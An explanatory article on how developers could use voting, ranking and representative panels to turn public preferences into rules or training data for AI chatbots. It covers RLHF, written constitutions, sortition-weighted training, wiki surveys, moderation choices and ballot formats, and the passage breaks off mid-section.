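# Ranking and voting as ways to turn public values into rules for AI systems

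## What it means to put an AI system's values to a vote

Ranking and voting let the developer of an AI system turn many people's views into one rule for how the system behaves. Most of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Typically, several hundred or several thousand people read possible answers to a sensitive question, or proposed rules for answering it, and mark which ones they prefer. The organisers count the votes, and the developer then trains a model on the result or uses it to amend the document that sets out how the model should behave. Companies and researchers have run such exercises since 2023, mostly as experiments whose results the developer was free to ignore.

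### Why a model needs a default

A chatbot has to answer in some way even when the user hasn't said how. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this fallback behaviour a default, the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how defaults fit into the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Users and outside developers can override defaults, but not the Spec's hard rules. Some defaults are easier to override than others. For example, tone may change in response to hints in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction.

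OpenAI lets users personalise the model, but this does not remove the need to choose a default, because a setting helps only the person who changes it. On politics, the company also limits how far the model may adapt by itself, so users who do not ask for a particular perspective get the default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 version of the Spec lets users ask openly for such a perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from guesses about what they would like to hear.

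OpenAI grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test. But however capable a model is, its intelligence does not settle how much weight its defaults should give one value against another. That is a good reason to think somebody has to choose, though it is not yet a reason to think the public should.

The choice matters because it affects so many people and can change without any of them asking. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had ChatGPT users in five US states with close Senate races send political questions through their own accounts during the 2026 midterm campaign and about a week after the election. Some questions asked which candidate better suited a stated priority, such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards,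 according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). The figures are preliminary, and the later questions were in the past tense ("who should I have voted for"), so the wording may account for some of the change.

At OpenAI, staff propose changes to the Model Spec and a group drawn from several departments approves them. A developer that wants to involve the public has to deal with disagreement. In *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes an exercise with about 1,000 participants, OpenAI concedes that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". If the model still has only one default, the developer needs a counting rule, which is a procedure for turning all the ballots into one result.

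### An example with 100 voters

A fictional case makes the problem concrete. A user describes a political dispute to a chatbot and asks who is right. The developer is considering three ways for the model to respond:

- **A**: say where the evidence points.
- **B**: set out both sides and take no position.
- **C**: give its own opinion.

It asks 100 people to order the three from best to worst, and they hand in these ballots:

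| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 18 | B | A | C |
| 13 | B | C | A |
| 18 | C | A | B |
| 18 | C | B | A |

The 33 voters in the top row prefer the evidence, then both sides, then the machine's opinion. The 18 who rank C, A, B want some kind of answer, so they like hearing both sides least. Every voter ranks all three options honestly and without ties.

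AI developers have already ruled out some of these options. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as biased if it presents political opinions as its own or covers only one side of a question on which several legitimate views exist. Under the second test, whether option A is acceptable depends on the dispute, since evidence settles some political arguments but does little to resolve others. Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, takes a similar position on option C, calling by default for professional reticence about the model's own opinions on hot-button issues.

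Members of the public divide along roughly these lines. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to rate what a good answer should do when a user asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. On average, participants favoured giving arguments on both sides, which is close to B, and marked down taking a clear one-sided stance. They also positively rated staying neutral *unless* the evidence is overwhelming, which leans towards A. The averages don't show how many people held each view, or whether the same people held both.

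### Responses, rules and values

The developer could have presented the three options to the 100 voters in several forms. They might have been finished answers to one question, say about rent control. They might have been written rules, such as "When a user asks who is right in a political dispute, set out both sides and take no position." Or they might have been the values behind such rules, for instance that people should reach their own conclusions about politics.

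Finished responses are the easiest to judge. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it in advance. But a preference between two responses does not show why people preferred one. An answer about rent control may have won because it was balanced, shorter or more confident, and the developer has to guess which before applying the result to a question about immigration.

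A written rule covers both questions but leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI cites a sentence from its own Spec, under which the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and admits that different readings of it would lead to different rankings of the same responses. Values apply more broadly still, but they determine less about which response is better. Two people who both want users to think for themselves could easily split between A and B, one believing that evidence helps people think and the other that a verdict stops them from doing so.

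OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes teams that tried different methods. One had participants vote on clauses of a policy. Another used a chatbot to turn conversations into "value cards" for participants to review. A third let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each.

*Stack ranking* is a form of ballot in which the voter orders a whole list of options from best to worst, as the 100 voters did. *Peer voting* means that participants vote on what other participants have proposed. An organiser can use either method alone or combine them by having people rank each other's proposals. CoVal used only stack ranking. Its participants ranked four responses to each prompt and could then write their own criteria, but nobody else saw what they had written. The difference matters because an organiser who writes all the options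 has decided a good deal before anyone votes.

### Two routes from a vote to a model

The first route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses votes on responses. A language model starts by learning to predict text from a very large body of writing, which leaves it fluent but poor at following instructions and prone to harmful output. RLHF comes after this training and has three steps.

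1. People compare responses. The developer collects two or more responses to each of many prompts and asks which one people prefer. A full ranking breaks up into pairs, so a ballot of A, B, C becomes "A over B", "A over C" and "B over C".

2. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores to the choices people make. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is

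$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is expected to win half of their comparisons. If the gap is one point, the higher-scoring response is expected to win 73%, and if it is two points, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

3. The developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can shift a large share of the model's answers.

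The second step is the problem because it treats people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true score. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A to response B and 40 prefer B. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.4 points. It would learn the same gap if all 100 preferred A but each had a 40% chance of picking the wrong button. In the second case the developer should simply give people A, but in the first, 40 people actually prefer B, and the score doesn't distinguish them from people who pressed the wrong button. So RLHF does count votes, as Halpern and colleagues stress, by a rule that few developers chose with voting in mind. It also extends the result from the responses people saw to new ones, from the sampled prompts to all others, and from a small group of raters to everyone who uses the model.

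The second route uses a written document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. A rule that wins a vote becomes a clause in that document. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original method, Constitutional AI, uses such a document to train a model. The model drafts an answer, receives a principle from the constitution, and revises the answer to fit. After several rounds with different principles, the final version becomes training material. Next, another model reads a prompt, some principles and two candidate answers, and the developer records how likely it is to pick each. The developer then uses those judgments to train a reward model, as in the first route, except that an AI system reading the constitution replaces the people comparing answers.

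In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude now uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

A written constitution appeals to people who want the public involved. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) observe that preference data leave a model's values unstated, whereas people can read a constitution, cite it and argue with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same case for public debate. But a written constitution doesn't remove the need to combine people's views. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution many people helped to write is already the product of some way of doing so, and someone still has to decide what happens when two of its principles conflict. A constitution also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.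 At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, said he could not claim that Claude follows its constitution every time (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026).

### What social choice theory offers

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's differing preferences into a collective decision. Theorists work out which properties a voting rule should have, such as treating all voters alike, and prove which of them one rule can satisfy together.

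Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Developers who collect feedback already have to decide whom to ask, what form the feedback should take, and how to combine the replies. If they make these decisions ad hoc, they risk repeating mistakes that voting theorists understood long ago. In one example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known counting rules each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

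The paper predicts that a principled approach would make systems fairer by giving more people a say, make feedback more accurate, and win wider acceptance. The claim about accuracy rests on research into voting on matters of fact, so it applies only to factual questions. A large and varied group might judge well where the evidence in a dispute points, but no fact settles whether a chatbot ought to tell people where it points. Some evidence from trials supports the claim about acceptance. OpenAI reported that one of the teams it funded found that people saw voting methods as fairer when the methods registered strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

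However, a counting rule cannot give a vote all the authority it needs. Someone must decide who may vote, and on what, before there are any voters to approve those decisions. Beltoft and colleagues compare this to the founding of a state, where the authority that would legitimate the process does not exist until the process is over. They do not think this problem is fatal, but they ask organisers to be open about who designed the procedure and by what mandate.

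### From the 2023 grants to the exercises of 2026

OpenAI gave the field much of its early money and attention. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow within the limits of the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision through a transparent process. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions included how an assistant should handle the views of public figures, when it may give medical or legal advice, and whether its answers on subjects like women's rights should vary with local culture. The company said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

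Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. According to OpenAI's January 2024 account, the ten winning teams found that people could sometimes agree. One process produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of each political group (Democrats, independents and Republicans) supported. But the teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. In one team's sessions, a small group always objected strongly to any restriction on what the assistant could answer, and majority voting left that group with outcomes it firmly opposed. OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to bring the work into its own models.

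Anthropic published Collective Constitutional AI in October 2023, an experiment in which members of the US public proposed principles for a constitution and voted on one another's. In pilot studies that followed, OpenAI had around 1,000 people review model behaviour and proposed rules. In August 2025 the company reported on the exercise in which about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked responses. The CoVal data came out in January 2026. A month later, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tested a form of RLHF designed to match its raters to the make-up of the US adult population, using the 75 clauses of a public constitution as the standard for evaluation.

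Companies kept control of the main documents. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on its 2026 constitution, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. He said at the panel in September that the company does not present the document as a constitution "flowing from the governed", Harvard Gazette reported. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models the same month. In October, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the Spec around five values.

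Beltoft and colleagues want organisers to state how much power they are handing over. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of citizen participation, which runs from participation staged to justify a decision already made, through consultation, to real control. OpenAI's 2025 exercise belongs in the middle, because the company adopted some of the changes its participants' rankings pointed to, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

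## Choosing the voters and the list of options

After deciding how much power to hand over, an organiser must still choose who votes and which options are on the list. Both choices come before the voting, and either can determine the result. In the example with 100 voters, 51 people rank A above B and 49 rank B above A. If the organiser had happened to recruit two people who prefer B in place of two who prefer A, the majority would have preferred B. And if the organiser had left A off the list, its supporters would have had to choose another option.

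### Whose views should count

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice of voters a question of standing, meaning whose ethical views are included in the process that sets an AI system's behaviour. He argues that somebody has to decide this before the process begins, and Beltoft and colleagues make a similar point about the founding of a state. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

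His main example is a self-driving car. Passengers want to arrive sooner, while almost everyone else benefits if the car drives slowly and uses less energy. If the car learns its default speed from its passengers, everyone else has no say. A developer that polls only its own users about how its chatbot should answer political questions also leaves out people affected by the result, since people who never use a chatbot still live under governments that its users help elect.

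Some people with a stake cannot vote. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, though parents can partly look after their children's interests. Future people have less protection, because most of us care less about distant events than near ones. He expects their interests to get little weight unless designers give them standing from the start. He also asks whether animals and AI systems should have standing. AI systems are easy to copy, so they could outvote everyone else if they had votes. For anyone who cannot answer, he considers a proxy who tries to state what they would want, but somebody must then choose the proxy. A simpler remedy for a chatbot's default is to repeat the vote every few years so that children and later users get a turn, but this does not help with decisions that are hard to reverse.

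Seth Baum thinks all this weakens the case for collective decisions, because designers who hoped to avoid ethical judgments end up making them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; a different Baum) likewise argues that combining people's views only relocates the moral commitments, and often hides them. This is a good objection to presenting a vote as neutral, but a weaker reason not to hold one. A designer who decides that all American adults may vote still doesn't know what they will choose, and, as Seth Baum accepts, a designer who writes the rule alone also has to decide whose interests matter.

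How carefully an organiser must choose voters depends on the role they play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's responses. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the best raters are those who answer as the designers would. They may provide evidence, in which case a medical question needs doctors and a question about what the public finds offensive needs something like an opinion poll. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the developer consents.

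The roles also need different quality checks. Developers often test raters against answers that the designers have prepared. This test suits raters who stand in for the designers, but in a public vote it would exclude people for disagreeing with the company.

### Volunteers, paid raters and quota samples

The cheapest way to find voters is to publish a link and accept whoever responds. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an online vote on ideas for a greener city that the New York mayor's office held from October 2010. The office advertised it at community meetings and on social media, and 1,436 people took part. Salganik and Levy draw no conclusions about New Yorkers in general, because the participants were not a random sample.

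Volunteers differ from other people in fairly predictable ways. In citizens' assemblies, ordinary people meet to learn about an issue and recommend policies. Those who accept an invitation tend to be older and better educated than those who don't, according to Flanigan and Volić's *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) says they often differ in ideology too. A vote on AI will probably attract people with strong feelings about AI.

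Paying participants brings in some people who would not otherwise take part. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Only 10% said they were not at all familiar with language models.

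Paid raters may also answer without having a view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of ratings. The majority verdict on harmfulness then changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing careless raters may improve the data, but it is also a decision about who votes. If people with weaker English answer less consistently, removing inconsistent raters will skew the sample again.

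Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of voters matters. They drew small groups from their American and British samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Larger groups generally chose models that suited others better. In the American sample, 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

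Groups of 100 White people chose slightly better for the American sample as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this. No group could have chosen a model that pleased most people, because even the most popular one came first only 45% of the time when American participants compared up to four models.

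In a quota sample, a survey company recruits people until the sample matches the census on chosen characteristics, which deals with the skews an organiser can foresee. For Anthropic's public constitution, Huang, Liao and colleagues matched 1,002 American adults by age, gender, income and region, but could not include race because they depended on the survey company's demographic tools (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

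Huang and colleagues also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data, even after attempts to explain the subject. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But of the 42% who had not, some had presumably heard of it by the time of the vote, and others may have had no interest in AI even as their employers and schools were starting to use it.

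Quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics the organiser includes. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that citizens' assemblies have rarely selected members by political views, which has left them politically unbalanced. It describes a panel that did use political views as a criterion. Leaving political views out of the quotas would be a serious mistake for a vote on how a chatbot should discuss politics. Organisers could also ask the public which characteristics of the population a panel should match, a question that *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) addresses.

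The size of the sample also matters. For a random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on an even split is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 for 1,000. The 51 to 49 result in the example would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the wider public prefers A to B. A larger sample narrows this margin but doesn't correct a skew in who is sampled.

### Drawing a panel by lot

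Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery (sortition). In the procedure Flanigan and Volić describe, the organiser invites a large random sample of residents and puts those who accept into a pool. A computer then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas that keep its makeup close to the population's.

Because of the quotas, volunteers cannot all have the same chance of being selected. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 20, and matching the population requires 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates. Each graduate has a chance of 8 in 80, or 10%, and each non-graduate 12 in 20, or 60%. Keeping the chances close to equal is much harder with several quotas at once, and organisers use algorithms that make them as equal as the quotas allow. More equal chances are fairer and give volunteers less to gain by lying about themselves.

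Many different panels can satisfy the same quotas. Some algorithms choose from only a few of these panels, so certain volunteers are nearly always selected together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a lottery that stays as close to a simple random draw as the quotas allow and leaves the organiser no discretion. Organisers regularly use lotteries like these. Flanigan and Volić report that they used one free website, Panelot, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

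A lottery selects panel members from the people who volunteer, but it doesn't affect who volunteers. If the young people who accept an invitation to discuss AI are keener on technology than those who ignore it, the panel will overrepresent young technology enthusiasts even if it meets its quota for young people. A city can write to a random sample of addresses, but AI developers have no equivalent because nobody has a list of all the people a chatbot affects. A list of account holders would leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and an invitation in one language would leave out most of the world.

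### Training a model on a representative panel

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies the lottery to existing data. Three researchers at Cornell University tried to select a panel resembling American adults from 1,394 of Kirk and colleagues' raters. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each within 10% of its target. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

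Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, first makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This protects people with rare combinations of characteristics from having almost no chance. The researchers used the lottery in two ways:

- For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel of 145 and trained a model only on its members' comparisons.
- For the *soft panel*, they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection. In the example of the graduates, a non-graduate's views would count six times as much as a graduate's.

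In both cases each rater's comparisons were averaged first, so that prolific raters had no extra influence. If $L_i$ is the model's average error on rater $i$'s comparisons and $\pi_i$ is that rater's chance of selection, the two methods minimise

$$L_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in \text{panel}} L_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{\text{all } i} \pi_i L_i$$

The soft version equals the average of the hard version over all the panels the lottery might draw.

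The researchers trained versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. As baselines, they used models trained on the whole pool without weighting, models trained on an American sample already included in the data, and a version they had not trained.

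They measured the models against the 75 clauses of the public constitution that Huang and colleagues had produced. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, shuffling them each time. The table gives the results for the largest models as average Borda scores, from 0 (always last) to 4 (always first).

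| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| Ready-made American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

All six counting rules (Borda, Copeland, Kemeny–Young, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows) gave the same order. They all used the same 15,000 rankings, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend on the counting method, but it adds no new evidence about the models. In direct comparisons, the hard-panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the soft-panel model did so only 52.0% of the time. The soft-panel model's advantage was even slimmer at smaller model sizes.

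The gap between the two panels is hard to explain by representation alone. The soft panel is an average over possible hard panels, so it should do nearly as well. The researchers drew only one hard panel, which may have been a lucky one. They also gave every model the same number of training updates, so the hard-panel model went over each comparison about 20 times on average, the one trained on the American sample about 12 times, and the other two only twice. The models that went over their comparisons more times ranked higher.

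Retraining the two models with less data for fewer updates did not change their order, but the hard-panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained in the same way on a randomly chosen panel of 145 would help separate the effect of representation from that of repetition, but the five models compared did not include one.

Most of the panel also lived outside the United States, although its quotas were based on American proportions of traits such as age and religion. Of its 145 members, 56 were in the United States and 27 were in Britain. GPT-5.2, rather than Americans, judged how well the models' answers followed certain clauses, and those clauses came from a vote that excluded people unfamiliar with AI. The study gives some reason to try representative panels, but it doesn't establish that the public would prefer the resulting model.

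### How the 2023 risk exercise built its list

Even a representative group can vote only on the options it is given. Flanigan and Volić make this point about participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They write that the stage at which organisers cut many proposals to a shortlist has "an immense amount of power" over the result, yet researchers have studied it much less than the final vote.

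An exercise from June 2023 shows how such a list comes about. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans which risks from AI mattered most. Its report, Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), sets out the steps:

1. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. The organisers wanted to identify risks for which researchers could build evaluations, or tests of model behaviour.
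2. They recruited 1,000 people to match the population by age, gender, income and region.
3. They gave participants the start of a sentence about what each of them wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public, and asked them to finish it.
4. They wrote 92 possible endings themselves. These seed statements covered kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks.
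5. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose one. They could also add their own, and after moderation 44 of these joined the list, for a total of 136.
6. The website, All Our Ideas, scored each statement by its wins and losses. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI.

This format is called a wiki survey, because participants help to write it while it is running. Salganik and Levy, who developed the method, give the formula that the website used in its early years. A statement with $w$ wins and $l$ losses scores

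$$s = 100 \times \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

A new statement starts with a score of 50. One that has won 66 comparisons and lost 32 has a score of 67, which means that it wins about two thirds of the time against the other statements on the list, not that 67% of people agree with it. A statement that has won its only comparison also scores 67, so readers need to know how many votes a score is based on, which the tables in the Collective Intelligence Project's report omit.

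Participants wrote the five statements that scored highest in the exercise. The top one, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The next four concerned sufficient regulation (66), controls against things like hate speech and planned violence (64), using AI to help and not hurt people (64), and preventing its use for subversive purposes (63).

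If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.3%, given that participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements. Salganik and Levy found something similar in New York, where participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. They offer two reasons. Participants there contributed far more ideas than the mayor's office, and their ideas varied more in quality, so some were very popular even though the average was lower. The first reason does not apply to the AI exercise, where organisers wrote most of the list.

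Wording probably helped. New York's top idea was to protect drinking water by banning fracking, a method of extracting gas, near the city's reservoirs. Officials already cared about the water supply but would have talked about "protecting the watershed". Some participants in the AI exercise may also have found better words for things the organisers had already thought of. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the organisation behind the website, claims that the public "expanded" the experts' agenda. The ranking supports that claim as far as wording goes, but it doesn't show whether the public raised new concerns or put familiar ones in more appealing language.

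Broad wording also makes the result harder to use. Few people would vote against using AI to help people, and that statement gives a developer nothing specific to do. The winning statement combines public understanding and over-reliance. The organisers recommended evaluations for over-reliance partly because of it, but some voters may have chosen it because they wanted clearer explanations of how AI works.

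They also concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The lowest score, 20, went to a statement in favour of getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". But a proposal to regulate AI like nuclear weapons came third from bottom, with 35. Voters apparently preferred moderate wording, whether for or against regulation. The list also contained 32 statements about governance and only three about the dangers of too much governance, so people who favoured light regulation had few chances to find a version they liked.

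### What moderators take off the list

The Collective Intelligence Project set its moderation criteria in advance. Its moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed statements the organisers could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

There is a case for this given the purpose of the exercise, because nobody can build an evaluation for whether AI should exist, and OpenAI was unlikely to close down because of a poll. But the organisers did not apply the same standard to the results. They acknowledged that the top concerns went beyond evaluations, and they made recommendations to governments as well as companies. A government could act on a proposal to restrict AI development even if OpenAI would not.

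The removal also changes what the ranking means. People who opposed AI altogether could only choose between ways of making it safer, and their votes counted as priorities for AI development. Readers can't tell from the scores whether these people made up 2% of the sample or 30%. An organiser who wants to keep the list practical could ask separately whether companies should be developing AI at all, and publish the answers next to the ranking.

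Huang and colleagues removed statements on similar grounds. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Many of those removed were duplicates or nonsense, but the moderators also took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. This technical limit in 2023 was not evidence of what people wanted. If developers later give models the ability to send reports, they will have no vote on that statement to consult. Moderators could have kept it and marked it as impossible for now.

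Large cuts are normal in this kind of exercise. In New York, the mayor's office accepted 244 of 464 contributed ideas, and the OECD accepted 231 of 534 in a similar vote on education. Organisers have to remove some duplicates because near-identical statements can distort the count. But the organiser decides which statements mean the same thing, and one acting in bad faith could abuse that power.

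### Seeds, rewriting and late entries

Seed statements give the first voters something to vote on and show later ones what a proposal should look like. When Huang and colleagues ran a pilot without them, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. For the real vote they wrote 21 seeds, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

They doubt that the seeds made much difference, because the list grew to 275 and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. That reasoning covers votes for the seeds but not the seeds' influence on what people wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own, so the first contributors had read all 21 seeds before they wrote anything. Later contributors then read what the first ones had written. Salganik and Levy cite an older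 experiment on what people value in a job. When researchers offered five answers, nearly everyone picked one of them, but when the question was open, almost 60% gave an answer that was not among the five.

Moderators also change people's words. Huang and colleagues expanded "Never sexually harass" into "The AI should never sexually harass users", which is clearer but protects only users. After the vote, they merged similar statements, such as a request for thoughtful and truthful answers and another for honest information, into single principles. This was sensible, but nobody had voted on the combined text.

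A statement added late can be judged only by the people who vote after it appears. Suppose the 61st voter in the example proposes an option D, under which the chatbot asks users whether they want the evidence or arguments from both sides. Only 39 people are left to judge it. All Our Ideas partly corrects for this by showing pairs with few votes more often. In Salganik and Levy's description, a pair with no votes is up to ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. D would soon catch up in the number of votes, but they would all come from late arrivals. If the organiser recruited students first and pensioners last, only pensioners would have judged D. Recruiting every group throughout the voting period avoids this, as does a second round in which everyone votes on the finished list.

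### What an organiser can publish

Outsiders can check most of these decisions if the organiser keeps records. The Collective Intelligence Project published its seed statements and moderation criteria, and Huang and colleagues released their anonymised voting data. A fuller record would include:

- How many people the organiser invited, how many accepted and how many each screening question removed. It should also compare the voters with the population on characteristics outside the quotas, such as political views and use of AI.
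- The lottery, if there was one. Flanigan and Volić describe a method in which the organiser publishes a list of acceptable panels and then draws one, with an equal chance for each.
- Every submitted statement in its original words, with the time it arrived, whether an organiser or a participant wrote it, and what the moderators did with it and why. They can withhold the text of abusive statements and still count them.
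- The number of votes behind each score and the margin of error. Since people may vote as often as they like in a wiki survey, the organiser should also show whether the ranking changes when every voter has equal weight.
- A test of the seeds. The organiser divides the voters at random into two groups, gives each group different seed statements, and compares what rises to the top. This costs more than the other checks, because each group has to be large enough to produce a reliable ranking, but it would show whether Huang and colleagues are right that seeds make little difference.

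## Choosing what to ask each voter

Once the organiser has voters and a list of options, they must decide what each voter does with the list. In the example, 100 people ranked all three ways of answering a political question. The developer could instead have asked them to choose between A and C, accept or reject each option, score each one, or divide 100 points among the three. These ballots differ in how much work voters must do and in what the organiser learns.

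### Five kinds of ballot

With ten options on the list, the choice looks like this:

| Ballot | What the voter does | What the organiser learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Puts all ten in order | The voter's preference in all 45 pairs | Strength of preference, and whether any option is acceptable |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two | The preference in one pair | The other 44 pairs, and strength of preference |
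| Agree or disagree | Answers yes or no up to ten times | Which options the voter accepts | The order among accepted options |
| Rating | Gives each option a number | Order and strength, on the voter's own scale | Whether one person's 7 means the same as another's |
| Point budget | Splits a fixed number of points | How the voter divides their concern | How much the voter cares overall |

A full ranking of ten options gives far more information than one choice between two, because ten options can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but it also takes far more work. Someone who builds the ranking by comparing two options at a time may need 22 comparisons, while a list of four may need five. If the options are chatbot answers of 200 words each, reading all ten takes about eight minutes. CoVal's participants ranked only four responses at a time, but for up to 20 prompts, so they could have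 had to read 80 responses. Ranking all 275 statements in Huang and colleagues' exercise would be impractical.

A single comparison is quick. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving four or five facts about each. The median answer took five or six seconds. But long lists contain many pairs. The 136 statements in the 2023 risk exercise form 9,180 pairs, so each participant judged a tiny fraction and the organisers relied on other people's answers for the rest.

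Unlike rankings, agree-or-disagree votes show where a voter stops finding options acceptable. If each of the 100 voters agreed only with their first choice, option C would lead with 36 votes. If each agreed with their first two choices, B would lead with 82, even though the rankings would be the same. A ranking also doesn't show whether a voter dislikes all three options.

Ratings show both the order and the strength of a voter's preferences, but people use scales differently. A voter who gives 10 to everything they like raises the average more than one who never goes above 6, even if both feel equally strongly.

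### What one comparison per person hides

Suppose the developer asks 100 people to choose between A and C, and 50 pick each. Perhaps nobody cares and they all chose at random, or perhaps 50 would be delighted with A and furious with C, and the other 50 the reverse. In the first case, the developer can use either option, but in the second, it might do better to look for a compromise. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, because each option wins equally often in both.

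Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* and work out what a second comparison adds. In their model, a list of numbers $\phi$ describes a response's qualities, and a second list $\theta$ gives how much a voter wants each quality. The voter's satisfaction with the response is $\theta \cdot \phi$, the sum of each quality times how much the voter wants it. Given two responses, the voter picks the one with the higher total.

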